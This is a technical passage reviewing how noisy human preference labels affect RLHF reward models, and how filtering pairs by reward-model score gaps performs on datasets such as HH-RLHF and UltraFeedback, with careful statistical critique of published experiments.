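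Wu sees a danger here because a developer who monitors only accuracy will not notice the noise. This is true, but the flip formula suggests a less alarming interpretation. Random swaps shrink the gaps but mostly preserve the order, which is what accuracy measures. HH-RLHF also contained noise before Wu added any. If 25% of its labels already contradicted the majority, swapping 30% at random would bring the total to 40%, since some swaps correct earlier errors. A loss of 4.5 points is small for that much noise.

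Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. The benefit shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%, yet every reward model scored its own choices higher as the number of candidates grew. A developer therefore can't detect the problem from the reward model's own scores. Wu judged the chosen responses with the reward model trained without swaps, which probably exaggerates the advantage of cleaner labels.

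Random errors in the labels also biased the scores toward longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. A plausible explanation is that length is easy to learn and still available to the model when the labels give weaker evidence about quality.

In another of Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while swapping the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. This result is harder to interpret because one would expect the opposite. Reversing a clear pair moves p from 0.95 to 0.05, while reversing a close one moves it only from 0.55 to 0.45. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful.

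#### Errors that depend on the pair

Sun and colleagues made errors more likely on close pairs. A large reward model acted as the annotator and chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is its score for the better response minus its score for the other. β controls how careful the annotator is, and lowering it from 10 to 0.5 raised the error rate from 5% to 38% on 40,000 labels.

One study compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers trained to predict, from each response alone, whether it won its comparison. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. Both were small models trained on fixed embeddings, so the 10% threshold may not apply when a developer trains a whole language model as the reward model.

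*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a systematic error on HH-RLHF by flipping labels according to length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. Once the flip rate reached 20%, a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. Methods that assume random errors can therefore be worse than no correction when the errors follow a pattern.

### What fewer comparisons cost

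A developer can reduce noise by discarding doubtful pairs, but this leaves less data. Aouad and colleagues studied how the benefit of optimising against a reward model depends on M, the number of comparisons, and K, a limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point. K is a KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of responses change. They find that the gain grows roughly as:

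√min(log M, K)

The dependence on M comes from selecting the best response among those compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and even someone who knew the quality of all of them could do no better than choose the best. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many random responses exceeds the average by an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, Bradley-Terry noise does not lower this limit.

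The gains in their experiment followed this curve as M increased from 600 to 300,000, even when 33.6% of the labels contradicted the annotating model's ranking. The good fit shows that gains keep growing in the same way with noisy labels, but not that noisy labels give the same gain as clean ones for a given M.

If data is the limit and constants are ignored, halving M from 300,000 to 150,000 multiplies the gain by:

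√(log 150,000 / log 300,000) = √(11.9 / 12.6) = 0.97

The loss is about 3%. If K is the limit, halving the data costs nothing.

The constants could make the loss somewhat larger. In the theory, M is multiplied by the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The experiment chose the best of at most 8,192 responses, which corresponds to a K of at most about 8, well below log 300,000. The amount of data could therefore be the limit at M = 300,000 only if the share was about 1% or less, and at 1% halving M would cause a loss of about 4%. For the smallest reward model with noisy labels, a curve in log M also fitted about as well as one in √log M, and on that curve the loss would be 5% to 6%.

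These figures apply to losing a random half of the data, because the smaller datasets in the experiment contained fewer prompts, which Aouad and colleagues had put in an order unrelated to quality. Discarding every pair on one topic could harm the reward model far more on that topic, while discarding duplicates or wrong labels might do no harm. The experiment also did not use human labels or train the language model with reinforcement learning.

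By the flip formula, 300,000 labels with 20% flipped at random are worth about as much as 108,000 clean ones. If a developer discards half of the pairs, the remaining 150,000 are worth more than the full set only if their flip rate is below about 8%. Unless the errors are systematic, a filter that discards half the data is therefore worthwhile only if it removes most of the flips.

### How closely artificial noise resembles a crowd's

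Crowd disagreement varies from pair to pair, so uniform flips imitate it poorly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Uniform flips also put errors on clear pairs, where real annotators seldom make them, so they probably exaggerate the damage to score gaps. Flipping a third of labels uniformly limits every ideal score gap to at most 0.69. Bradley-Terry noise can set the same share of labels against the better response without changing the ideal gaps, because the reward model already assumes this kind of disagreement.

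The experiments probably understate the harm in other ways. Most of them use errors that don't favour any particular feature of a response, whereas crowds reward length, agreement and, as Hosking and colleagues found, an assertive tone. The judges may share these biases. Gao and colleagues trained their judge on the same human preference datasets that supplied their prompts, so if the crowd overvalued length, the judge probably did as well, and that bias would count as correct in the experiment.

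The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to random mistakes, which do limited harm up to a total error rate of about 20% or 30%. They don't show how much of a real dataset's noise is random, but a sample of expert labels can help a developer find out. Suppose the expert prefers the shorter response on 40% of all pairs. If the crowd's errors were uniform flips, the crowd would choose the longer response in about 40% of its disagreements with the expert. If it chose the longer one in 60% of 200 disagreements, the margin of error would be about seven points, so chance would not explain the difference, and the developer should deal with the length bias before the overall error rate.

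## Estimating how strong each preference is

A random sample with extra labels shows how often annotators disagree, but a developer who wants to remove doubtful pairs or give them less weight needs an estimate for every pair in the dataset. The estimate can cover how unevenly the crowd would split on a pair and whether the existing label matches the majority's choice. A method that estimates the split well can still be useless for checking the label.

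The table gives the work each method would take for a dataset the size of HH-RLHF.

| Method | Work for 160,000 pairs | Estimate for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model trained on the dataset | One training run | Score gap |
| Average of ten such models | Ten training runs | Mean score gap and its spread |
| Six outside reward models | Six rounds of scoring, no training | Six score gaps, or a count of votes against the label |
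| Twelve judgments by a language model | 1.9 million queries | A split such as 9–3 |
| Annotators' strength ratings | One more answer per label | A grade such as "slightly better" |
| Response times | None, if the interface records them | Seconds |
| Comparing two preferences at a time | 320,000 comparisons, at two per pair | A place in a ranking |

### Reward models trained on the same labels

Lin and colleagues use the simplest method. They train one initial reward model on the whole dataset, sort the pairs by PD, and keep a chosen share from the top. Keeping a share is safer than setting a fixed threshold, because PD values depend on the model.

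Chance also affects the result of a single training run. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the ten reward models behind one of the noise estimates for HH-RLHF. Each model was trained on the same pairs in a different random order, and they estimate the strength of each preference by averaging the ten score gaps. The average was negative for about 15% of the training pairs in OpenAI's summary dataset, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF.

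Averaging matters most for close pairs. In one example, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind the user wants. The average gap is 0.0027, and the standard deviation across the ten models is 0.22. If the true average gap were 0.22 with the same standard deviation, a single model would get the sign wrong about 16% of the time, while the average of ten almost never would. On pairs with large gaps, one model is usually enough to find the sign. But the ten models share training data and a starting point, so averaging can't remove an error that all of them learn.

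The spread across the models is a poor guide to which pairs are close. Wang and colleagues found that it was lowest in the middle of the range of average gaps and rose where the gap was strongly negative or strongly positive. They suggest that some pairs with a strong preference contain simple patterns that the models learn unreliably. A developer who used a wide spread to identify close pairs would therefore pick many of the clearest ones.

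Score gaps may also understate how strong a preference is. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) asked GPT-4 to grade part of HH-RLHF on a four-step scale from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure". The grades were well spread, but their reward models' score gaps clustered around zero. Qin and colleagues conclude that the reward models lack confidence.

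That may be right, but random label errors also shrink the ideal gaps, and a judge given four named grades will probably use all of them. The scale also had no grade for pairs where the rejected response is better, so a mislabelled pair could get the same grade as a close one.

### Outside reward models and language-model judges

A developer can avoid training anything by using published reward models. *Clean First, Align Later* used six high-scoring models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response the higher score. One version of the method flags a pair when more than half of the models vote against its label, and a stricter version requires all six to do so.

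The main risk is that a vote can reflect something other than preference strength. Of 50 pairs that the majority rule flagged in HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or one that asked for product descriptions but supplied no product data. Flagging such pairs may be useful, but a flag doesn't mean that annotators chose the wrong response. Because nobody knows the correct labels for these datasets, *Clean First, Align Later* could not measure how many good labels the committee flagged by mistake.

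The same paper tested a cheaper alternative, in which GPT-4o scores both responses once. The two methods differed mostly on pairs whose responses were similar in quality. The paper argues that when both responses are harmful, a single judge keeps about half of the pairs, while the committee's votes are mixed and removal is more likely. But removal takes at least four votes out of six. If each vote were a coin flip, the committee would remove only 34% of these pairs, compared with about half for the single judge. If the committee does remove more of them, its members must share a tendency to vote against the labels.

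Repeating a judgment gives a finer estimate than a single verdict. The developer shows a language model the same pair several times, preferably changing the order of the responses, and counts how often it picks each one. A model that picks the same response 95% of the time has a 54% chance of producing a 12–0 result, compared with 28% for a model that picks it 90% of the time and 7% at 80%. At just under a cent per judgment, twelve judgments for every pair in HH-RLHF would cost up to about $19,000.

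When randomness is set low, the model repeats the same answer, so almost any pair looks clear. Even with suitable settings, the split in the model's answers may not match the split in a crowd's.

### Signals from annotators

Strength ratings take little extra work if the developer asks for them during collection. They are harder to add later, because someone has to reread every pair. Annotators also use the scale differently, so a "slight" preference from one may be as strong as a "clear" preference from another.

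*ResponseRank* deals with this by comparing ratings only within one annotator's work. Its training method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger gaps in reward. In the MultiPref experiment, a third of the comparisons could not be matched with a differently rated one from the same annotator, so the method treated them like ordinary labels. Using the ratings raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

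Response times are even easier to collect, and they can indicate preference strength because people tend to decide faster when a preference is strong. But some annotators read faster than others, and long responses take longer to read. The method therefore groups comparisons by annotator and text length, then assumes that the faster of two decisions within a group reflects the stronger preference.

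*ResponseRank* tested this grouping on small simulated datasets where the true preference strengths were known and response speeds differed greatly between groups of comparisons. When choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was 0.53 without response times and 0.68 when times were compared only within each group. Comparing times across all groups gave a correlation of 0.38, which was worse than not using response times at all.

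On MultiPref, response times failed even with grouping. The recorded time also covered rating the strength, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. An annotator with a strong preference may well have more to write. A developer who wants to use response times should record when the annotator makes the choice, before any further questions.

Estimating strength from agreement among MultiPref's four annotators worked best, raising the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. The estimate is the average of the four labels, where a clear preference for the chosen response counts as 1, a slight one counts as 0.5, and preferences for the other response count as negative. For example, three clear preferences for the chosen response and one slight preference against it give (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. But the Bradley-Terry model used for comparison was trained on only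 one of the four labels, so some of the gain may come from having more labels rather than from learning strength. The method also doesn't help when each pair has only one label.

In the remaining method, a judge sees two pairs of responses, each with its chosen response marked, and picks the pair in which the preference is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from a decision-analysis technique of the 1990s. This avoids calibrating a scale, but every comparison involves four responses and usually two prompts. The judge may have to decide whether the difference in quality between two poems is larger than that between two pieces of code. The judge must also treat both labels as correct, so the comparison has no sensible answer when one of them is wrong.

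The method is untested with people. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare randomly matched preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. GPT-4.1 called 7.9% of the comparisons ties. On the rest, it agreed with the order implied by the scores 75.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Training on 5,000 preferences with these comparisons barely improved the estimates of strength. The rank correlation between the trained model's gaps and the differences in UltraFeedback's scores was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for ordinary DPO. The two methods that used the scores directly reached 0.17 and 0.12.

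### How well score gaps match other judgments

Both main checks of score gaps use GPT-4. Lin and colleagues sampled 512 training pairs from HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 judge each pair twelve times, and sorted the pairs into fifths by PD.

| Fifth of the sample | Unanimous GPT-4 judgments | GPT-4's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Highest PD | over 50% | 83% |
| Lowest PD | under 40% | below 50% |

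PD is meant to measure strength, so it should mainly predict whether GPT-4's judgments are unanimous. It does predict unanimity, but many pairs in the lowest fifth were unanimous and many in the highest were not. Agreement with the human label differs more clearly between the lowest and highest fifths, by more than 33 points. Each fifth has only about 102 pairs, so each percentage has a margin of error of seven to ten points.

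Wang and colleagues tested their average gap on pairs that the ten models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of a group with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. This is stronger evidence because the models could not have memorised the labels. But each group is only about 3% of the held-out data, and the top and bottom groups are extremes, so the gap would be a less reliable guide for an ordinary pair.

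One argument for using GPT-4 in place of human annotators is that it agreed with them 91% of the time, while they agreed with one another 93% of the time. Agreement on preference data is typically only 60% to 80%. The comparisons behind the higher figures were probably easier than those in HH-RLHF, so GPT-4 may be less reliable on the pairs whose preference strength is in doubt.

The gaps look less accurate when compared with graded scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict. When Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's full training set, its gaps on test pairs had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the score differences. DPO gaps come from the language model's probabilities, so a separate reward model might do better. The scores are also imperfect. Still, a method can classify most labels correctly and give only a rough idea of preference strength.

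None of these checks involves asking a crowd, but a developer who has already bought several labels for each of a few hundred pairs can use them to check the score gaps too. Suppose the developer sorts 400 relabelled pairs into four groups by score gap, with four new labels on each pair. The share of new labels that match the old one would have a margin of error of about six percentage points in each group. If the average gap in a group is 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73% of the new labels will match. If only 60% do, the gaps are too large.

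### Absolute and signed gaps

Once every pair has a score gap, the developer can sort the pairs by the gap's absolute value, as in the definition of PD, or by its signed value. The two rules rank negative gaps very differently. The example below uses three real pairs from HH-RLHF, with the average gaps that Wang and colleagues report, and two invented pairs. The developer discards the two lowest-ranked pairs.

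| Pair (chosen response first) | Score gap | PD | Sorting by PD | Sorting by signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to give a singer's home address, or giving it | 9.16 | 9.16 | Keep | Keep |
| Invented pair 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Keep | Keep |
| Two similar questions about running | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | Discard | Keep |
| Invented pair 2 | −0.60 | 0.60 | Discard | Discard |
| "That's a tough one", or detailed advice on studying | −5.86 | 5.86 | Keep | Discard |

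In the last pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose the response that gave no advice. The label is almost certainly a mistake, but it is the second-clearest preference of the five by PD. The signed rule removes this pair first and keeps the two questions about running, from which the reward model learns very little.

Keeping such a mistake can do serious damage. During training, a pair's effect on the scores is proportional to σ(−Δ), the probability the model gives to the response the annotator rejected. At the gaps in the table, this is 0.997 for the mislabelled study question and about 0.0001 for the correctly labelled home address. Both start at 0.5 in a new model that scores all responses equally, but as the model learns from other pairs, the effect of the wrong label grows and that of the correct one almost disappears.

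The signed rule has its own drawback: a negative gap can also come from a legitimate minority vote. If the majority's choice leads by 2 points on each of 100 pairs and the crowd follows the Bradley-Terry model, about 12 of the labels will favour the other response, with gaps of −2. Sorting by signed gap removes these 12, so the remaining labels look unanimous and the new reward model becomes overconfident, as it does with majority-vote labels. Sorting by PD keeps all 100 labels and the original split.

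A developer who wants the clean loss and trusts the scores should therefore look at the negative gaps first, but there is little reason to remove them if the developer wants the expected loss.

#### Which rule Lin and colleagues used

Lin and colleagues define PD as absolute, but two of their results look like those of a signed measure. A small absolute gap should mean that the label is close to a coin flip, so GPT-4 should agree with it about half the time. In the lowest fifth, GPT-4 agreed less than half the time, though with about 102 pairs that could be chance. But Lin and colleagues add in a footnote that reward models trained on the pairs with the lowest PD were less than 50% accurate, which suggests that most of those labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they trained on the pairs with the lowest signed gaps.

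The published averages and variances suggest that PD is an absolute measure. For Llama-2, the 40% of pairs that the filter removed had an average PD of 0.37, and the published variances imply a standard deviation of about 0.23. Values spread evenly between 0 and 0.75 would have almost exactly this average and standard deviation. If PD were signed, the removed pairs would include all the negative gaps. But with this average and standard deviation, at most about 27% of the removed pairs, or 11% of the whole dataset, could be at or below zero. By comparison, the ten-model average was negative for 25% of HH-RLHF's training pairs.

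Both sets of results make sense if the initial model partly memorised its training labels. Suppose training on a pair raises its gap by 0.5. A pair with a measured gap of zero would then have a gap of −0.5 under a model that had never seen its label, and the Bradley-Terry model would give that label a 38% chance of being correct. The pairs with the smallest absolute gaps would therefore contain more wrong labels than right ones. This explanation is a conjecture, since Lin and colleagues do not report how far training moved the gaps. Anyone who reuses their released code should check whether it takes the absolute value before sorting, because without that step it would sort by signed gap instead.

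### When a reward model scores its own training data

Memorisation distorts the estimates in ways that are hard to detect from the scores alone. If the model has memorised a wrong label, the gap is positive and the label appears correct. If the model has only partly memorised it, the gap may be near zero and the preference appears weak. The effect probably also varies with preference strength, since Verhoeven and colleagues found that training on a pair improved the model's prediction for that pair more when the annotators' preference was strong. Memorisation was clearly incomplete in the ten-model study, because a quarter of the average gaps stayed negative.

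The standard remedy is to score each pair with a model that was not trained on it. The developer splits the dataset into two halves, trains one reward model on each half, and uses each model to score the other half. Training both models takes about as much compute as one run on the full dataset, but each model learns from fewer pairs. With five parts, each model trains on 80% of the data and scores the remaining 20%, which takes about as much compute as four full runs.

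When splitting the data, the developer should put pairs from the same conversation in the same part, because a model could otherwise score a response it was trained on. The models' scores may have different scales, so the developer should also rank the pairs within each part before combining the parts.

A version that needs less compute uses a single pass over the data. The developer can record each pair's gap just before the model trains on that pair, when it has not yet seen the label. Estimates for the earliest pairs are poor because the model has learned very little by then. But with ten runs in different random orders, each pair would fall in the second half of about five runs, and the developer could average its gaps from those runs.

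Holding pairs out does not remove errors shared across the whole dataset. Suppose the crowd likes long answers, and a reward model learns to add one point for every 100 extra words but only 0.2 points for correcting a factual error. The gap is then 0.2 for a pair in which the better response only corrects a factual error, and 1.5 for a pair in which the chosen response is 150 words longer but no better. The filter discards the first pair and keeps the second, so the next reward model is trained on even less evidence that accuracy matters. Splitting HH-RLHF in half would not help much, because the roughly 20 crowdworkers who supplied most of its labels would appear in both halves.

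Outside reward models can break this link, because different people labelled their training data. *Clean First, Align Later* reports better results from its committee of six than from the average of eight models trained on the target dataset, at least when the flagged pairs were removed. But public reward models are often trained on the same few public datasets, so some of the six may have been trained on the pairs they were scoring. They may also share a bias towards length or confident wording, and six models with the same bias are as likely as one to reject a correct label.

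The developer can check for such biases before removing any pairs. If the pairs with small or negative gaps contain an unusually large share of short chosen responses, refusals or technical questions, an expert should judge a sample of them. If the expert usually agrees with the original labels, the scores are at fault, and the filter would remove the examples that could correct them.

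## Filtering by preference difference and judging the result

Once every pair has a preference difference (PD), filtering is quick. The developer sorts the pairs by PD, keeps a share from the top and trains a new reward model on them. Checking whether this helped takes more work, and most published tests omit a comparison that would settle the question.

### The procedure

The developer first sorts the pairs by preference difference within each topic or labelling guideline and keeps the same share of each. Lin and colleagues do this for the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. A single cut across the whole dataset would change the mix of pairs as well as the preference strength. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports such a change in pairs built with AI ratings. The preferred response came from a stronger teacher model in about 30% of the selected pairs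 when the minimum rating margin was one or two points, and in 35% to 38% when it was three or more.

A gap chosen for one dataset would not carry over to another. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a training method that gives less weight to pairs beyond a chosen gap, can need very different gaps to retain the same share of pairs in two datasets.

The developer then trains a new reward model for each share under test, starting from the original language model. The initial reward model is a poor starting point because it has already learned from the pairs that the filter removed.

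Developers should compare each filtered reward model with one trained on a random subset of the same size and mix, and with one trained on the full data. The first comparison separates the effect of choosing pairs from the effect of having fewer pairs and training steps. If the filtered model beats the random-subset model but loses to the full-data model, the developer should keep all the pairs.

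### The experiment on HH-RLHF

Lin and colleagues set aside 40,000 of the roughly 160,000 training pairs for reinforcement learning and used the other 120,000 for reward models. Filtering kept between 40% and 90% of these pairs, in steps of ten percentage points, and random subsets served as controls. They then used each reward model to train a language model that had already learned to follow instructions. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with those that annotators had chosen, on 512 prompts from HH-RLHF's test set.

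They repeated the experiment with DPO, using gaps computed from a language model's probabilities. The table gives the win rate against the chosen responses, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

| Language model and method | Before preference training | Full data | Best random subset | Best PD subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
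| Llama-2 7B, reinforcement learning | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Filtering helped on both kinds of prompt. For Llama-2 trained with reinforcement learning, the win rate rose from 74% to 86% on helpfulness and from 86% to 93% on harmlessness.

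With 512 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of four to six points if the two sets of judgments are independent. The gains over the full data for Llama-2 and Mistral with reinforcement learning are well above this margin, the DPO gain is just above it, and the OpenLLaMA gain is within it.

These gains are also somewhat inflated, because the table shows the best of six shares, picked after the results were in. Even if the share made no difference, the best of the six win rates would be two or three points above their average because of chance in which prompts were chosen. Differences between training runs would widen this gap. Mistral's best random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points, although discarding 40% of the data at random should not help.

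The best random subset is a fairer baseline because it had the same advantage. PD filtering beat it by 6 to 11 points, but the subsets differ in size. A plot in the paper compares subsets of equal size, and PD filtering beats random selection at nearly every size for all three language models. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

The evidence for keeping any particular share of the data is weaker. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping 50% to 60% of HH-RLHF and suggest that a reward model trained on less learns an oversimplified preference. But OpenLLaMA did best at 40%, the lowest share they tried, so its best share could be lower.

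The experiment also used only one dataset and one judge, GPT-4, which may be biased towards the filtered model. GPT-4 agreed with the labels much more often at high PD than at low PD, so filtering moves the training data toward GPT-4's own choices. This improves the data where GPT-4 is right and the crowd is wrong. But if GPT-4's preferences merely differ from the crowd's, the filtered model would still win more often. Human judgments on a few hundred prompts would help distinguish these two cases.

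### Calibrated accuracy and calibration

Lin and colleagues' Llama-2 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out labels whether they were trained on filtered data, a random sample or all the data. This is weak evidence against filtering. The test set had only 1,000 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about three points, and its labels were noisy too. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, an increase in true accuracy from 80% to 84% raises measured accuracy only from 65% to 67%.

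Lin and colleagues rely instead on "calibrated accuracy", the average probability σ(Δ) that the reward model gives to the response preferred by the label in each test pair. It rose as they filtered more strictly and fell as they shrank the random subsets. Despite its name, it does not measure calibration. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response an 80% probability, about 80% of labels favour that response.

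Suppose a reward model agrees with the annotators on 70% of pairs, and the absolute difference between its two scores is the same for every pair. Multiplying all its scores by a positive constant changes that difference but not the rankings.

| Absolute gap | Predicted probability for its favoured response | Accuracy | "Calibrated accuracy" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.62 |
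| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 0.69 | 1.22 |

The model is well calibrated only in the second row, where the log loss is lowest. "Calibrated accuracy" keeps rising in later rows, so this metric rewards overconfidence.

A reward model that predicted the crowd's exact split on every pair would give the labelled response an average probability of p² + (1 − p)², which is the agreement rate A. A model can exceed A only by being overconfident on some pairs, so an average above A indicates a fault.

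Filtering tends to raise the preference difference whether or not the reward model improves. The remaining labels contradict one another less, so training pushes the scores of the two responses further apart. Training on a small random subset lowers it, probably because the model trains for fewer steps.

To test calibration properly, a developer needs held-out pairs that have not been filtered. The developer sorts them by absolute gap, divides them into groups of about 1,000, and compares each group's average predicted probability for the higher-scored response with the share of labels that favour it. If the model predicts 85% and the labels agree 72% of the time, it is overconfident.

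A second test shows whether filtering changed anything besides the scale of the scores. The developer divides each model's score gaps by a single constant, chosen to minimise that model's log loss on half of the held-out pairs, then measures the log loss on the other half. If the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data have the same log loss after this correction, filtering has mainly stretched the scores.

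Stretched scores could also explain why win rates rose by ten points while accuracy barely changed. Doubling every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as doubling β, the strength of optimisation. The filtered reward models may therefore have raised win rates by strengthening optimisation rather than by rewarding better responses. The DPO result does not rule this out, since less contradictory labels also let DPO move the language model further. A simple check would be to rescale the reward models' scores to equal spread before reinforcement learning, but the published paper does not mention doing this.

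### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* provides a broader test, PrefCleanBench, which applies 13 cleaning methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset on the helpfulness and safety of responses to harmful prompts. The main test trains Llama3-8B first on the chosen responses and then on the pairs with DPO. A separate published reward model, called the gold reward model, scores the trained model's responses.

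One method averages each pair's reward gap over eight models and removes the pairs with the smallest averages. The gaps are signed, so it first removes pairs in which the response labelled worse gets a much higher reward, whereas a PD filter would keep them. The table shows the average gold reward after removing different shares of the pairs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
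|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 54,825 | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996 | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8,677 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Removal raised the average reward in only six of the 16 cases. *Clean First, Align Later* reports that removing 20% to 30% of the pairs works best, but the best share differs from row to row. Some of the variation must be chance. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% of the pairs lowered the reward by 0.85, but removing another 10% reversed the drop. If runs can differ that much, a gain of 0.33 on HH-RLHF is weak evidence by itself.

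The steady decline on UltraFeedback is more convincing, and a difference in label quality could explain it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives classifier-based estimates of about 6% label noise for UltraFeedback and 39% for HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is probably too high, but UltraFeedback clearly has fewer errors for a filter to find.

Two other gold reward models both scored the gap-filtered model above the unfiltered one on HH-RLHF and below it on the other three datasets. This further suggests that the benefit of filtering by reward gap may be specific to HH-RLHF, the only dataset that Lin and colleagues used.

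#### Majority vote by outside reward models

Filtering with the committee of six published reward models gave the highest average reward in the main test. Removing the pairs where more than half of the models disagreed with the label raised the reward from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF, from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2 and from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback. Scoring HH-RLHF with the committee took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, while the gap method took up to 16 hours to train and run eight models.

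The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF held for all five language models in the benchmark. The reward fell for three of the five on HelpSteer2 and for two on UltraFeedback.

Average reward may overstate how well this method works, because the committee and the gold reward model are the same kind of system. If both tend to score long or cautious answers higher, the committee removes labels that contradict this tendency, and the gold model then gives the result a higher reward. The two alternative gold models do not remove this concern, since one comes from the same series as a committee member.

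The benchmark's tables also have no random subsets for comparison. One method ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model rates most complex, less than 4% of HH-RLHF. It reached a reward of 6.72, higher than both the full data and the best result from filtering by reward gap. Complex prompts may be unusually valuable, or this training setup may do better with less data of any kind. Training on 6,000 random pairs would have shown which explanation is right.

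#### What a win-tie rate above 0.5 means

PrefCleanBench also reports a win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data beats or ties with the model trained on the original data. GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, once in each order, and the benchmark averages each response's two scores. Ties are probably common on such a coarse scale.

If two models are equally good and tie on a share t of prompts, each wins half of the rest. The win-tie rate is then:

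(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

If two equally good models tie on 40% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 0.70. A rate above 0.5 is therefore not evidence of improvement unless the tie rate is known. A rate below 0.5 means that the cleaned model lost outright on more than half of the prompts, as it did on HelpSteer2 with 10% of pairs removed, where the rate was 0.46.

The other 15 results for gap filtering were all above 0.5, even though average reward fell in nine of them. In a more extreme case, the committee's win-tie rate on HelpSteer2 with CPO, a variant of DPO, was 0.705 while average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31. Each rate also comes from only 200 prompts, so its margin of error is six or seven points. Counting a tie as half a win would put the break-even point at 0.5 for any tie rate.

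### What a filter with perfect scores can remove

If filtering works badly on real data, researchers can't tell whether the filtering method or the scores are at fault, because the true preference strengths are unknown. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment where they added errors to labels from a large reward model. They filtered with the same reward model's scores, which were the true preference strengths in this experiment.

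Their filter keeps a pair if the reward model's confidence in its favoured response is above a threshold. Confidence is the sigmoid of the absolute gap, so this is PD filtering on a different scale. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a PD of 1.39. Raising the threshold by 0.1 removed almost 20% of the data, and a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half.

At 0.8, filtering consistently improved the trained language model when the errors followed Bradley-Terry probabilities or came from random errors in the scores. These errors fall mostly on close pairs, so removing them lowers the error rate.

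Filtering did not help against uniform flips. A flip is equally likely at every gap, so removing close pairs leaves the error rate unchanged and the developer with less data. Sorting by signed gap would expose many of the flips, but this gets harder as noise increases if the scores are less reliable. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), clean and flipped pairs separated clearly when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped but overlapped more at 40%.

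Very strict filtering, at a threshold of 0.99, hurt for all three kinds of error because the loss of data outweighed any gain in quality. The best threshold would probably be lower for a real developer, because errors in the developer's scores would make the filter remove some clear pairs and keep some close ones.

### Evidence from 2026

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared strong and weak preferences in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B separately on each subset with DPO. The model did best when trained on the largest differences and worst when trained on the smallest.

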